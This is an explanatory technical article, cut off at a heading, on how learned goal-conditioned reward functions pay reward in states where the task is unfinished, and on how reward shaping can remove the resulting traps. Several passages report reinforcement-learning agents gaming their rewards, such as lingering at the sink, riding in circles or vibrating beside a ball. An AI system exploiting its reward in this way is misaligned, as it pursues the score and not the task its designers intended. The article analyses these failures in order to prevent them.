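# Off-Goal Rewards in Learned Goal-Conditioned Reward Functions

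## Goals, rewards and reward functions learned from data

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts over time toward behaviour that earns more of it. The designer therefore specifies the task through the reward, but for many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula. A robot with a camera has no variable that records whether a cup is in a sink, so engineers fit a reward function to data, such as demonstrations, labelled images or human judgments. A learned reward function can score the finished task correctly and still give some reward in states where the task is unfinished. These are off-goal rewards, and an agent may learn to collect them instead of finishing the task.

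Suppose an engineer tells a household robot to put a cup in the sink. The learned reward function correctly returns 1 when the cup is in the sink. It also returns 0.3 when the robot stands at the sink still holding the cup, which the engineer didn't ask for. It returns 0 in all other states.

A real case like this example appears in *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019), which trained reward functions on commands such as "move pan to living room" in simulated houses. A common error of the learned functions was to reward the agent for reaching the drop-off place without putting the object down. Fu and colleagues say this error made agents succeed less often at carrying tasks than at plain navigation, but their results only partly support that. In houses the model had never seen, agents that maximized the learned reward completed 32.1% of carrying tasks and 39.4% of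 navigation tasks. On new tasks in familiar houses, however, they completed 56.7% of carrying tasks and 47.8% of navigation tasks. It is therefore unclear how much the error lowered the success rate.

### The basic terms

A state, written s, is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, where the cup is, whether the gripper is closed. An action is what the agent does next. A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. One attempt at the task is an episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

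return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s when an agent follows a particular policy, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. "Optimal" always means optimal under some reward function, whether or not that function describes what anybody wanted.

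A goal-conditioned reward function r(s, g) takes a state s and a goal g, which may be an image, a sentence or a target state, and returns a number. One such function can serve many tasks, since "cup in the sink" and "cup on the shelf" are two values of g. A goal state is a state in which the requested goal is achieved, and every other state is an off-goal state. In practice, the function usually receives a camera image or video clip instead of the full state. This can make goal states hard to distinguish from off-goal states, because a cup resting in the sink and a cup gripped just above it can look much alike.

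The simplest version is the sparse reward, which is 1 if s achieves g and 0 otherwise. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a typical form, in which the agent receives 0 until its distance to the goal falls below a small threshold, then receives 1 and the episode ends. Some researchers instead give the agent a constant penalty for each step until it reaches the goal, an alternative that *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) also describes. In both forms, the true reward, r, is the same for every state short of the goal. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that this makes r hard to learn from, because an agent that has never reached the goal can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. Engineers use the learned reward, written r̂ and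 pronounced "r-hat", as a substitute for r.

### Ways to learn a reward function

The most direct method is to train a success classifier. Engineers collect images or videos of finished and unfinished tasks, label them 1 and 0, and train a network to predict the label. The agent then receives the predicted probability of success as its reward, or a reward of 1 whenever that probability passes a threshold. Examples labeled 0 are called negative examples. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover. For example, a classifier trained on full sinks and empty sinks may not learn to give a low score to a cup held over the sink. An image of that cup would be a hard negative, which is a negative example that closely resembles success.

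Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. It assumes that the expert behaves almost optimally for that reward. In the maximum-entropy version that Fu and colleagues used, the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its return. Each training step raises r̂ where the experts go more often than the current best policy does, and lowers it where the policy goes and the experts do not. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. An expert who carries the cup to the sink and lets go looks optimal under a reward given only for the cup being in the sink, and can look just as good under one that also gives a little on arrival, as long as letting go remains worthwhile.

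Learning from comparisons asks less of people. A person watches two attempts, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry model turns scores into choices:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r̂(B) − r̂(A)))

Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities fit the answers. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems showing that a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, can replace the human judge. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the scale has no natural zero. In the cup example, a sensible judge prefers a robot that reached the sink to one that never left the table, so correct answers to fair questions will raise the score of an off-goal state.

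Rewards based on similarity between embeddings need the least new data. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to an image or a sentence, such that related items lie close together. The reward measures how close the embedding of the current image is to that of the goal, for instance −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where φ and ψ are the networks that embed the state and the goal and d is a distance. A network such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, can supply embeddings without any robot training. *Yuheng* (2026) lists the common complaints that the distances have no calibrated scale from 0 to 1 and that they degrade when the camera angle, the lighting or the robot's body changes. An image can also look similar to the goal when the task is far from complete.

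Much recent work uses progress models built on vision-language models. Such a model takes the instruction and the video so far and returns a progress reward, a score for how much of the task is complete. *TOPReward* (2026) defines the problem this way, with one score for every prefix of the video. The training labels are often based on elapsed time. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames the target t/T. If the robot reaches the sink at frame 90 of 100 with the cup still in its hand, that frame is labeled 0.9.

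Engineers accept such labels because graded rewards tend to work. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared reward types on three simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained on learned progress scores improved nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no success reward did markedly worse. Yet elapsed time is only a proxy for achievement. The November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none reliably detected when a task went backwards. Setbacks that followed an object being put in the wrong place were especially hard to detect, and each specialised reward model caught at most half of them.

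### Off-goal reward and related errors

Off-goal reward is reward that the learned function gives at an off-goal state where the true reward gives none. If the true reward is sparse, the 0.3 at the sink is off-goal reward, and so is nearly all the reward a progress model gives before the end. Off-goal reward is therefore often deliberate. Reward shaping adds reward before the goal to speed up learning, whether by design or by accident. One form, potential-based shaping, adds the discounted change in a score of the state and leaves the best policy unchanged. The 0.3 is accidental shaping without that guarantee, though it may help at first by drawing the robot to the sink.

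Recent models still make the cup-and-sink mistake. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, reviewed failed robot attempts by hand and found that their reward model sometimes credited moderate progress when the robot had lined up an object with its receptacle but not released it. They describe such errors as rare, though they attribute 15% of the model's reviewed failures to misleading visual cues of this general kind.

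A false positive reward is a success reward given at an off-goal state, such as when the classifier labels the cup as delivered while the gripper still holds it. A false negative reward is one withheld at a goal state. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), random flips from failure to success hurt learning much more than random flips from success to failure. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, false positives did more harm than leaving out the additional reward altogether. Random flips may understate the problem, because when an error is tied to one recognisable state, such as standing at the sink, a policy can learn to return to that state.

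### Two different failures

Off-goal reward can spoil training in two ways that call for different remedies.

Suppose the robot collects its reward at every step, and the episode ends once the cup is in the sink. Letting go immediately earns 1. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, holding the cup forever earns 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … = 3. Holding on is therefore the optimal policy under r̂, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner. A large enough off-goal reward can cause trouble even without accumulating. In real-robot tests comparing Robometer with RoboReward, Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its maximum reward for unrelated achievements, such as picking up the wrong object. The maximum reward also ended the episode, so the error reinforced the wrong behaviour and removed the chance to correct it. The policy trained on RoboReward's scores reached 55% success,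 compared with 85% for Robometer.

Now suppose the robot is rewarded only once, for the state in which the episode ends. The cup in the sink is worth 1 and the cup in the gripper 0.3, so the optimal policy is to put the cup in the sink, but the robot may never learn to do so. If, early in training, it gets the cup into the sink on one release in five and otherwise drops it on the floor, letting go earns 0.2 on average, less than holding on. Training then discourages the attempts through which the robot would have learned to release the cup properly. The robot has reached a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve although a very different policy would earn more. This can happen even when the reward function is not learned from data. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) gives a toy task in which a reward for being near the goal is highest at the goal, but the agent gets stuck elsewhere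 because of where it starts.

Telling these failures apart requires knowing the best policy under r̂, which is possible only in small worlds like the one Fu and colleagues used. They computed the optimal policy for their rewards learned from demonstrations exactly, and it completed 66.9% of the training tasks, so the rewards themselves caused the failures on the remaining third. A standard trial-and-error learner using the same rewards completed 8.0%. Off-goal reward does not explain all of that drop, since success with a reward fitted directly to the true one fell even further, from 86.1% to 7.5%, because the learner explored too little. But adding a shaping term to guide the learner raised success to 54.7% with the directly fitted reward and only 12.9% with the reward learned from demonstrations. Fu and colleagues suspect that small spurious rewards hindered the learner before it ever received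 the large reward at the goal.

Nobody can compute the optimal policy on a real robot, so researchers look at training results instead. Schroeder and colleagues sort failures into "reward hacking", where predicted reward is high and true success is low, and "signal-limited" failures, where both are low. This is useful, but it does not separate failures where the reward favors something other than success from failures where the policy has not learned to succeed. A robot that holds the cup because holding earns the most reward can produce the same results as one that never learned to let go. In an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy learning to assemble a nut collects more and more predicted reward without ever succeeding. The curves alone do not show whether success would have earned more. If it would not have, someone has to change the reward or how the agent collects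 it. Otherwise, better exploration or a more capable initial policy (the policy before training on r̂) might be enough.

Both failures differ from goal misgeneralization, in which a system receives correct feedback throughout training but then competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). In the best-known case, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, where there was no reward. The robot at the sink, by contrast, receives a reward of 0.3 for standing there.

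## Why a model that recognises the goal also rewards other states

The robot at the sink receives a reward of 0.3 because nothing in training lowered that reward to 0. Every method of learning a reward compares the function with data only at some states, or only through totals over many states, so the remaining values depend on how the network generalises. The goal usually appears in the data, so its reward tends to be right. The rewards for other states depend on the kind of data.

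### Demonstrations

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adjusts r̂ by comparing where the experts go with where the current best policy goes. The gradient that Fu and colleagues used for this is

gradient = Σ (ρᴰ(s, a) − ρᴾ(s, a)) · ∇r̂(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, ρᴰ(s, a) is how often the demonstrators take action a in state s, and ρᴾ(s, a) is how often the best policy under the current r̂ does. (The formula leaves out the goal to stay short.) Where the two counts agree, the bracket is zero and that state contributes nothing to the update, whatever r̂ pays there.

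A reward for arriving at the sink can therefore survive training. As long as r̂ rewards letting go highly enough, the expert and the policy both hold the cup at the sink only for a moment. Their counts nearly cancel whether r̂ gives a reward of 0, 0.3 or 0.8 there, so training corrects the reward only if the policy starts to linger.

States that the expert never visits get little correction for a different reason. Suppose the robot has just two options: deliver the cup, for a learned return of 10, or wait in the hallway, for 0.3. Since probability grows exponentially with return, the model gives waiting a probability of e^0.3 / (e^0.3 + e^10), or about 0.00006. The experts never wait, so the bracket for waiting is −0.00006. Its sign is correct, but it has little effect next to the much larger updates that the network receives from other states and tasks. If waiting had a return of 9, its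 probability would be 0.27 and training would push it down hard. The method therefore corrects an off-goal reward strongly only when that reward comes close to competing with the goal. Fu and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the noise and small artifacts in the rewards from their house-navigation experiment. They note that small variations may not change the best policy's path when there is a large reward at the goal.

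More demonstrations would help only up to a point, because even complete knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) counts what is missing. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), since its probabilities must sum to 1 in each state. That leaves n numbers free, one for every state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for every reward that fits a given maximum-entropy policy π. Without its time indices, it reads

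r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over where the action may lead, and v is any function of the state at all. Raise v by 0.3 at the sink, with γ = 0.9. The new reward pays the robot an extra 0.3 for acting there, but it also takes 0.27 away from any action that leads there. Discounted back to the moment of that action, the extra 0.3 is worth 0.27, so the two cancel and the expert's policy still fits perfectly.

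This freedom is called potential-based shaping, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) traces its guarantee to a 1999 proof. Shaping does not change the best policy as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned the reward. In a house with a different layout, the same action may lead somewhere else. A network that has learned the old penalties and rewards for each state can then reward the robot at the sink without having penalised it for the approach.

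*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, beyond potential-based shaping, the reward can also change arbitrarily on events to which the optimal policy gives probability zero. These changes do not have to cancel out. In a small world, a maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, so in theory almost no events have probability zero. But Fu and colleagues used ten demonstrations per task, which is too few to distinguish a probability of 0.00006 from zero.

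### Success classifiers

A success classifier learns from labels on individual states, so its errors can be obscured by average accuracy rather than by visit counts. Training fits its outputs to the labelled examples, and testing measures the share of correct answers over a set of test states. Reinforcement learning, however, trains the policy to visit the states that the classifier rewards, which may include states it wrongly classifies as successes.

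In a world of 10,000 states with exactly one goal, a classifier that is right on 99.9% of states makes ten errors. If it recognises the goal, all ten are false positives, so it counts eleven states as success. A robot wandering at random among the states would meet a false success only about once in a thousand steps. But if the eleven states are equally easy to reach, the first one it finds has a ten in eleven chance of being false. Once training begins to reward a false success, the robot learns to return to it, and the share of its episodes that end in a false success can rise from almost none to almost all.

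An accuracy test would probably not reveal this. A random sample of 500 states from this world contains none of the ten false positives about 60% of the time. A stricter accuracy target would not help much either, because a classifier that labels every state a non-goal is already 99.99% accurate. The share of predicted successes that are real, here one in eleven, is a more useful measure, but measuring it requires test states that include the rare false positives.

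The example assumes that errors are scattered at random. Real errors tend to cluster around states that look like success, which can make them more or less harmful. A false positive in a corner that the robot can't reach has no effect. But a cup held over the sink lies directly on the way to the goal, so the robot will encounter that error before it reaches the real success.

Current judges can also be biased towards "yes". *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies together with a model of their environment, uses a small vision-language model to judge from 16 video frames whether an attempt succeeded. The judge answered "yes" too often when asked for a plain yes or no, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as successful only if the judge assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. This cut false positives substantially on 40 hand-labelled attempts. With only 40 attempts, however, a false positive rate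 of 7% would still be compatible with the result even if all of them had been failures and the judge had rejected every one. A threshold also doesn't help in states where the judge wrongly gives "yes" a high probability, and a policy in training can find those states as easily as any others.

### Partly fulfilled instructions

An instruction with several parts can be half fulfilled, which makes it less clear what the reward function should return than for a yes-or-no goal such as "the cup is in the sink". In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) break an instruction into required actions, required states and the order in which they must occur. A trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is a partial match if it meets only some of these conditions. They argue that reward functions trained on language will almost inevitably reward partial matches. Networks trained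 by gradient descent respond smoothly, so an input halfway between a match and a mismatch tends to get a score in between. Splitting instructions into smaller pieces does not fully solve this, because even "cut down the tree" contains both an action and an object, and because the networks are often insensitive to order.

To separate the effect of partial rewards from the effects of poor data or a weak network, Huang and colleagues wrote a simulated reward model by hand. It compared the agent's past actions and states with target trajectories for each instruction. They ran it in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the true reward is rare, with instructions from players' forums. The agent combined PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with RND, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The "learning speed" in the table is the area under the learning curve, and higher is better.

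| Language reward added to PPO and RND | Learning speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Simulated: full matches only, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Simulated: partial matches at half reward, in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Simulated: partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained network | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Partial matches always earned less than full ones, so the intended behaviour still earned the most reward, but agents learned far more slowly than with no language reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the policy update. In their analysis, the part of the update that points towards acceptable policies is proportional to the gap between the average reward of those policies and the reward of partially matching ones. Raising the reward for partial matches narrows this gap and so weakens that part of the update.

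The version that ignored order failed in a room where the agent has to climb down, cross the room, fetch a key, return to where it started and leave through the door on the left. The reward for the last sentence was available from the beginning, close to the starting point, so the agent kept walking to the door, which it could not open without the key.

The problem also occurs with the trained network, not just with simulated rules. Huang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 clips labelled by crowd workers and added hard negatives, yet agents using it did about as badly as those using the order-blind rule. It is less certain which flaw was to blame. Maps of where the agents went resembled those for the rule that rewarded partial matches in the correct order, but their success rate equalled that of the order-blind rule. The network may well have had other faults too.

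Language rewards still helped in some of these experiments. PPO without the bonus for unfamiliar states failed in every room, and adding the strict language reward made it succeed in every run. In the easiest room, agents with a language reward learned faster than the PPO and RND baseline. Partial rewards therefore seem to do the most harm in long tasks that the agent could have explored well without help. These results all come from one game, and Huang and colleagues say the effect may vary with task difficulty. They also note that a flawed language reward may be worth having where free exploration is dangerous.

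### Similarity between embeddings

Rewards based on similarity have the same weakness, and it is easier to measure. The follow-up study, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, took matched pairs of trajectories and instructions and altered one item in each pair by reversing the trajectory, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, swapping the order of two steps, or cutting one step off. After these changes, none of the trajectories fulfilled its paired instruction, but the similarity scores stayed high. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on such scores collected reward across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

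The simplest reward of this kind is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP without any further training:

r̂(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g) / (‖φ(s)‖ ‖ψ(g)‖)

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image and ψ(g) that of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". No data from the task enters this formula, so nothing fixes the score of any particular state, including the goal. Every image gets some score, and the score is exactly 0 only if the two embeddings happen to be perpendicular. Off-goal reward is thus the normal case, and what matters is how much more the goal pays than the states around it.

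The image encoder puts a ceiling on that difference. If all embeddings have length 1, then for any two states s and s′

|r̂(s, g) − r̂(s′, g)| ≤ ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the encoder places "cup held over the sink" at a distance of 0.05 from "cup in the sink", their rewards differ by at most 0.05, however the instruction is worded.

Results from Rocamonde and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each described in one sentence. Five of them, including kneeling and the splits, reached a 100% success rate as judged by a human rater. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" reached 0%. The researchers think the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. They blame the encoder for the results on the two arm poses, because both look much like ordinary standing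 and CLIP may not pick up the difference. If so, a robot that just stands would collect nearly the full reward.

They also tested a correction, which they call goal-baseline regularization. It needs a second sentence describing the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Write g and b for the normalized embeddings of the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, L for the line through them, and s for the normalized embedding of the image. The reward becomes

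r̂ = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point on L closest to s, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is the cosine reward again. With α = 1 the reward depends only on how far the image lies along the direction from baseline to goal, and everything else about the image drops out. That direction may miss something relevant, and in most cases intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme.

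The correction helped in MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The plain cosine reward peaked at roughly the right place but was so uneven elsewhere that agents failed to learn. After the researchers drew the scene with realistic textures and applied the projection, the reward rose along the slope, and agents succeeded every time for most values of α. Realistic textures also raised the kneeling humanoid's success rate from 36% to 91%. However, the projection can never move two embeddings further apart, so if the encoder barely separates crossed arms from ordinary standing, no value of α will increase the difference.

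A better encoder can make training succeed. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. They measured how well each reward agreed with human labels using EPIC distance, which for tasks of this kind depends only on the correlation between the reward and the labels. Agreement improved smoothly with model size, but the success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest. Correlation over a set of labelled images is an average, like accuracy, and here it did not predict the size at which training would start to work.

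*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) provides evidence that such rewards can be imperfect without being exploited. Agents trained only on a vision-language reward also increased the true reward, although a systematic gap remained between the two. The researchers saw no case in which the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. They limit this finding to their training budget, and a longer or more capable search could have produced such a case.

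Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, show what a reward looks like when the embeddings hold too much that is irrelevant to the goal. They study zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on recorded movements without any rewards and receives its task only afterwards. The agent learns an encoder φ that turns each state into a list of numbers, and a family of policies indexed by vectors w. To set a task, an engineer supplies some states labelled with their true reward and computes the w that minimizes

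Σ (r(s) − φ(s) · w)²

over those states. After rescaling, w serves two purposes. It defines the predicted reward φ(s) · w, and it selects the policy that the agent will follow.

When rewards are sparse, fewer than 1% of the labels differ from zero. The encoder has to serve every possible task, so most of the numbers in φ(s) describe things irrelevant to this particular goal. The least-squares fit still gives each of them a weight based on its accidental correlation with the few rewarded states. In maze navigation, the resulting reward stayed high across nearly the whole room containing the goal. It could lead an agent to the right room but gave little indication of where in the room to go.

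Nakshbandi and colleagues added a training penalty that makes each embedding concentrate on fewer coordinates. The predicted reward then peaked at the goal and fell off towards the edges of the room. Average success on 45 navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. The sparser encoder also tracked the true signal better, and its advantage stayed roughly constant as the number of labelled states grew from 10,000 to the full dataset, which suggests that the embeddings are the bottleneck rather than the number of labels.

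Whether the sharper reward caused the higher success rates is less clear. In the large navigation maze, success rose from 57.2% to 70.6%, but the predicted reward did not track distance to the goal significantly better. In a puzzle task, success rose from 15.6% to 22.0%, although neither version's reward tracked distance at all. Since w also selects the policy, a cleaner w may raise success rates in ways that a map of the reward doesn't show.

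### Progress models

Progress models are meant to give rewards before the goal is reached. A robot that has carried the cup to the sink has done most of the job, so 0.9 is a fair score. It would be wrong to give the same score to a robot that dropped the cup in the hallway and reached the sink with an empty gripper.

Labels based on elapsed time do not prevent a model from rewarding other states, because they set the score only for frames from successful demonstrations. The frames near the end of each video show the sink, the cup and the outstretched arm, and a network can match the labels by relying on any of the three. If it relies on the sink, the demonstrations will not reveal the mistake, because none shows the robot reaching the sink without the cup.

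In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021) presented an early system of this type, in which a network predicts goal proximity, an estimate of how few actions remain before the goal. They warned that the network can be wrong at states outside the demonstrations, and that a policy will exploit states where it overestimates proximity. They still preferred it to networks that only learn to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, since those can succeed by relying on irrelevant details. They argued that predicting progress on a continuous scale requires more information about the task itself. That is plausible, but anything that changes steadily during a video can stand in for progress. For example, a network that only counted frames would correctly order the frames of every successful demonstration.

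Zhang and colleagues describe a check for this in their survey, which is to show the model the same video with a different instruction. If the score hardly changes, the model is measuring general motion, changes in the scene or the passage of time. They point out that such a model can produce a smooth and plausible curve that is entirely wrong, and that tests built only from successful demonstrations can't expose the problem. Some confusions also arise because a single image doesn't show which stage the task has reached. When a robot has to move several objects one after another, the first pick and the second look nearly identical, so a model without memory may give them the same score.

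Mistakes in the demonstrations can also teach the model to reward the wrong states. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) notes that progress estimators can count human mistakes as progress, particularly in precise work where a small misalignment ruins the result. Suppose a demonstrator knocks the cup against the rim of the sink and spends 20 of 100 frames recovering. Time-based labels rise by 0.2 over those frames, so the model learns to reward knocking the cup.

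Playing successful videos in reverse is an easy way to show a model what going backwards looks like. *ProgressFlip* (2026) argues that reversed videos do not capture real physical failures, and that models trained on them systematically overestimate progress in unfamiliar states. For example, a reversed video of a cup being placed in a sink shows the cup rising into the gripper, whereas an untrained policy is likely to let the cup slip out and roll under the table.

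Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, compared the rewards that several models gave to one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. An attempt scored a point whenever the model's progress estimate exceeded its previous maximum. With GVL, which uses a general vision-language model to judge progress, the failed attempt scored 97% as many points as the successful one. The figure was 88% for Robometer; 84% for RoboDopamine, which estimates progress by comparing images from before and after a step; 82% for VIP, which measures distance to the goal in an embedding; and 50% for the paper's own model, RARM.

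These percentages come from a single pair of videos and are affected by the scoring rule, which counts how often an estimate reaches a new high, regardless of how high it goes. An estimate that jitters upward in tiny steps can therefore earn as much as one that follows real progress. RARM's own result depended heavily on a rule that discards uncertain matches. When Yang and colleagues switched that rule off, the failed attempt earned almost twice as much as the successful one.

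## When off-goal reward makes stopping short the best policy

An off-goal reward changes the best policy only if an agent can earn more by collecting it than by reaching the goal. The size of the reward matters less than whether the agent can collect it repeatedly and what the agent earns once it reaches the goal.

### How little it takes to keep the robot at the sink

Suppose the robot is in an off-goal state that pays d for every step it stays there. The goal is k steps away and pays R on arrival, and the steps in between pay nothing. If the robot stays forever, its return is

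d + γd + γ²d + … = d / (1 − γ)

If it heads for the goal, it receives R on the k-th step, which is worth γ^(k−1) · R now. When reaching the goal ends the episode, nothing more follows, so staying is the better policy if

d > (1 − γ) · γ^(k−1) · R

Now suppose the episode continues and the goal pays R for every step that the cup remains in the sink. Heading for the goal is then worth γ^(k−1) · R / (1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels, and staying is better only if

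d > γ^(k−1) · R

With γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Steps to the goal | Threshold if the goal ends the episode | Threshold if the goal keeps paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

The robot holding the cup at the sink is one step from the goal. Its reward of 0.3 is thirty times the threshold in the first design but less than a third of the threshold in the second. The same learned reward function therefore makes stopping short the best policy in the first design but not in the second. Even in the second design, stopping in a state with a reward of 0.3 is better than continuing if the goal is more than 120 steps away, because discounting shrinks the distant reward too much.

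In the first design, raising γ lowers the threshold at which off-goal reward makes stopping short the best policy. One step from the goal, the threshold is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. Engineers raise γ so that agents will plan for rewards far in the future, but this also lets small rewards add up for longer.

A time limit does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot stays for m steps and only then heads for the goal. Compared with going at once, it gains

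(1 − γ^m) · (d / (1 − γ) − γ^(k−1) · R)

The first factor is always positive, so delaying by any number of steps has the same threshold as staying forever. In an episode of 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the best policy at the sink is to hold the cup for 99 steps and let go on the last, for a return of about 19.3 instead of 1 for letting go immediately. Under this policy, the cup ends up in the sink only if the robot keeps track of the time.

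The first threshold also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which matters for rewards learned from comparisons, since those have no natural zero. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, the goal gives 0, the sink −0.7 and every other state −1. Staying at the sink forever then has a return of −70 and letting go has a return of 0, so the trap disappears, although the differences between the scores are unchanged. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the general rule that adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all possible trajectories from a state have the same length. Tasks that end at a goal or at a failure break this condition. A robot that loses reward at every step may also gain by ending the episode through a failure.

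### The circling bicycle and potential-based shaping

An agent can also loiter by moving in a loop. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and lost nothing when it rode further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Later accounts often place these circles around the goal, but the original passage places them around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes the passage in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

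Klassen reduces the case to a short row of states without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. To speed up learning, an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. A step to the right then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. It can repeat this without limit, so its total reward eventually exceeds what it could get by reaching the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar case, in which a robot rewarded for touching a football learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate.

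The remedy is to charge the agent for going back as much as it earned for going forward. Potential-based shaping does this by giving every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding the following reward to each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the engineer chooses. They also showed that, without assumptions about the environment, an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. Such a reward is not always harmful. For instance, the 0.3 at the sink is not potential-based, but it does no damage when the goal keeps giving reward.

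The theorem holds because the potentials cancel. Over three steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle cancel, so over N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Shaping then changes every policy's value at a state s by the same amount, −Φ(s). As Klassen notes, it therefore preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

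When episodes end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) can remain in the return, and the agent influences which state it ends in. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first gives 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the zero-reward state whenever γ is above 10/99. The solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends, including when it ends because time runs out. If the robot is still at the sink with the cup in its hand at that point, the last step must subtract the remaining potential.

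To apply this to the sink, the engineer uses 0.3 as the sink's potential instead of as a reward, with γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the sink earns 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297. Each step of holding on earns 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003. Letting go ends the episode and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Holding on forever earns a discounted total of −0.3, so letting go is better by exactly 1, as it is under the true reward. The robot still receives an early reward for reaching the sink, but it can't gain by staying there.

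Some recent methods turn learned scores into potentials for this reason. This precaution was rare in older practice. Knox reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars and examined in detail eight that included shaping. None used a recognised safe method, and their designers did not discuss whether the shaping was safe.

### Rewards that the agent can collect only once

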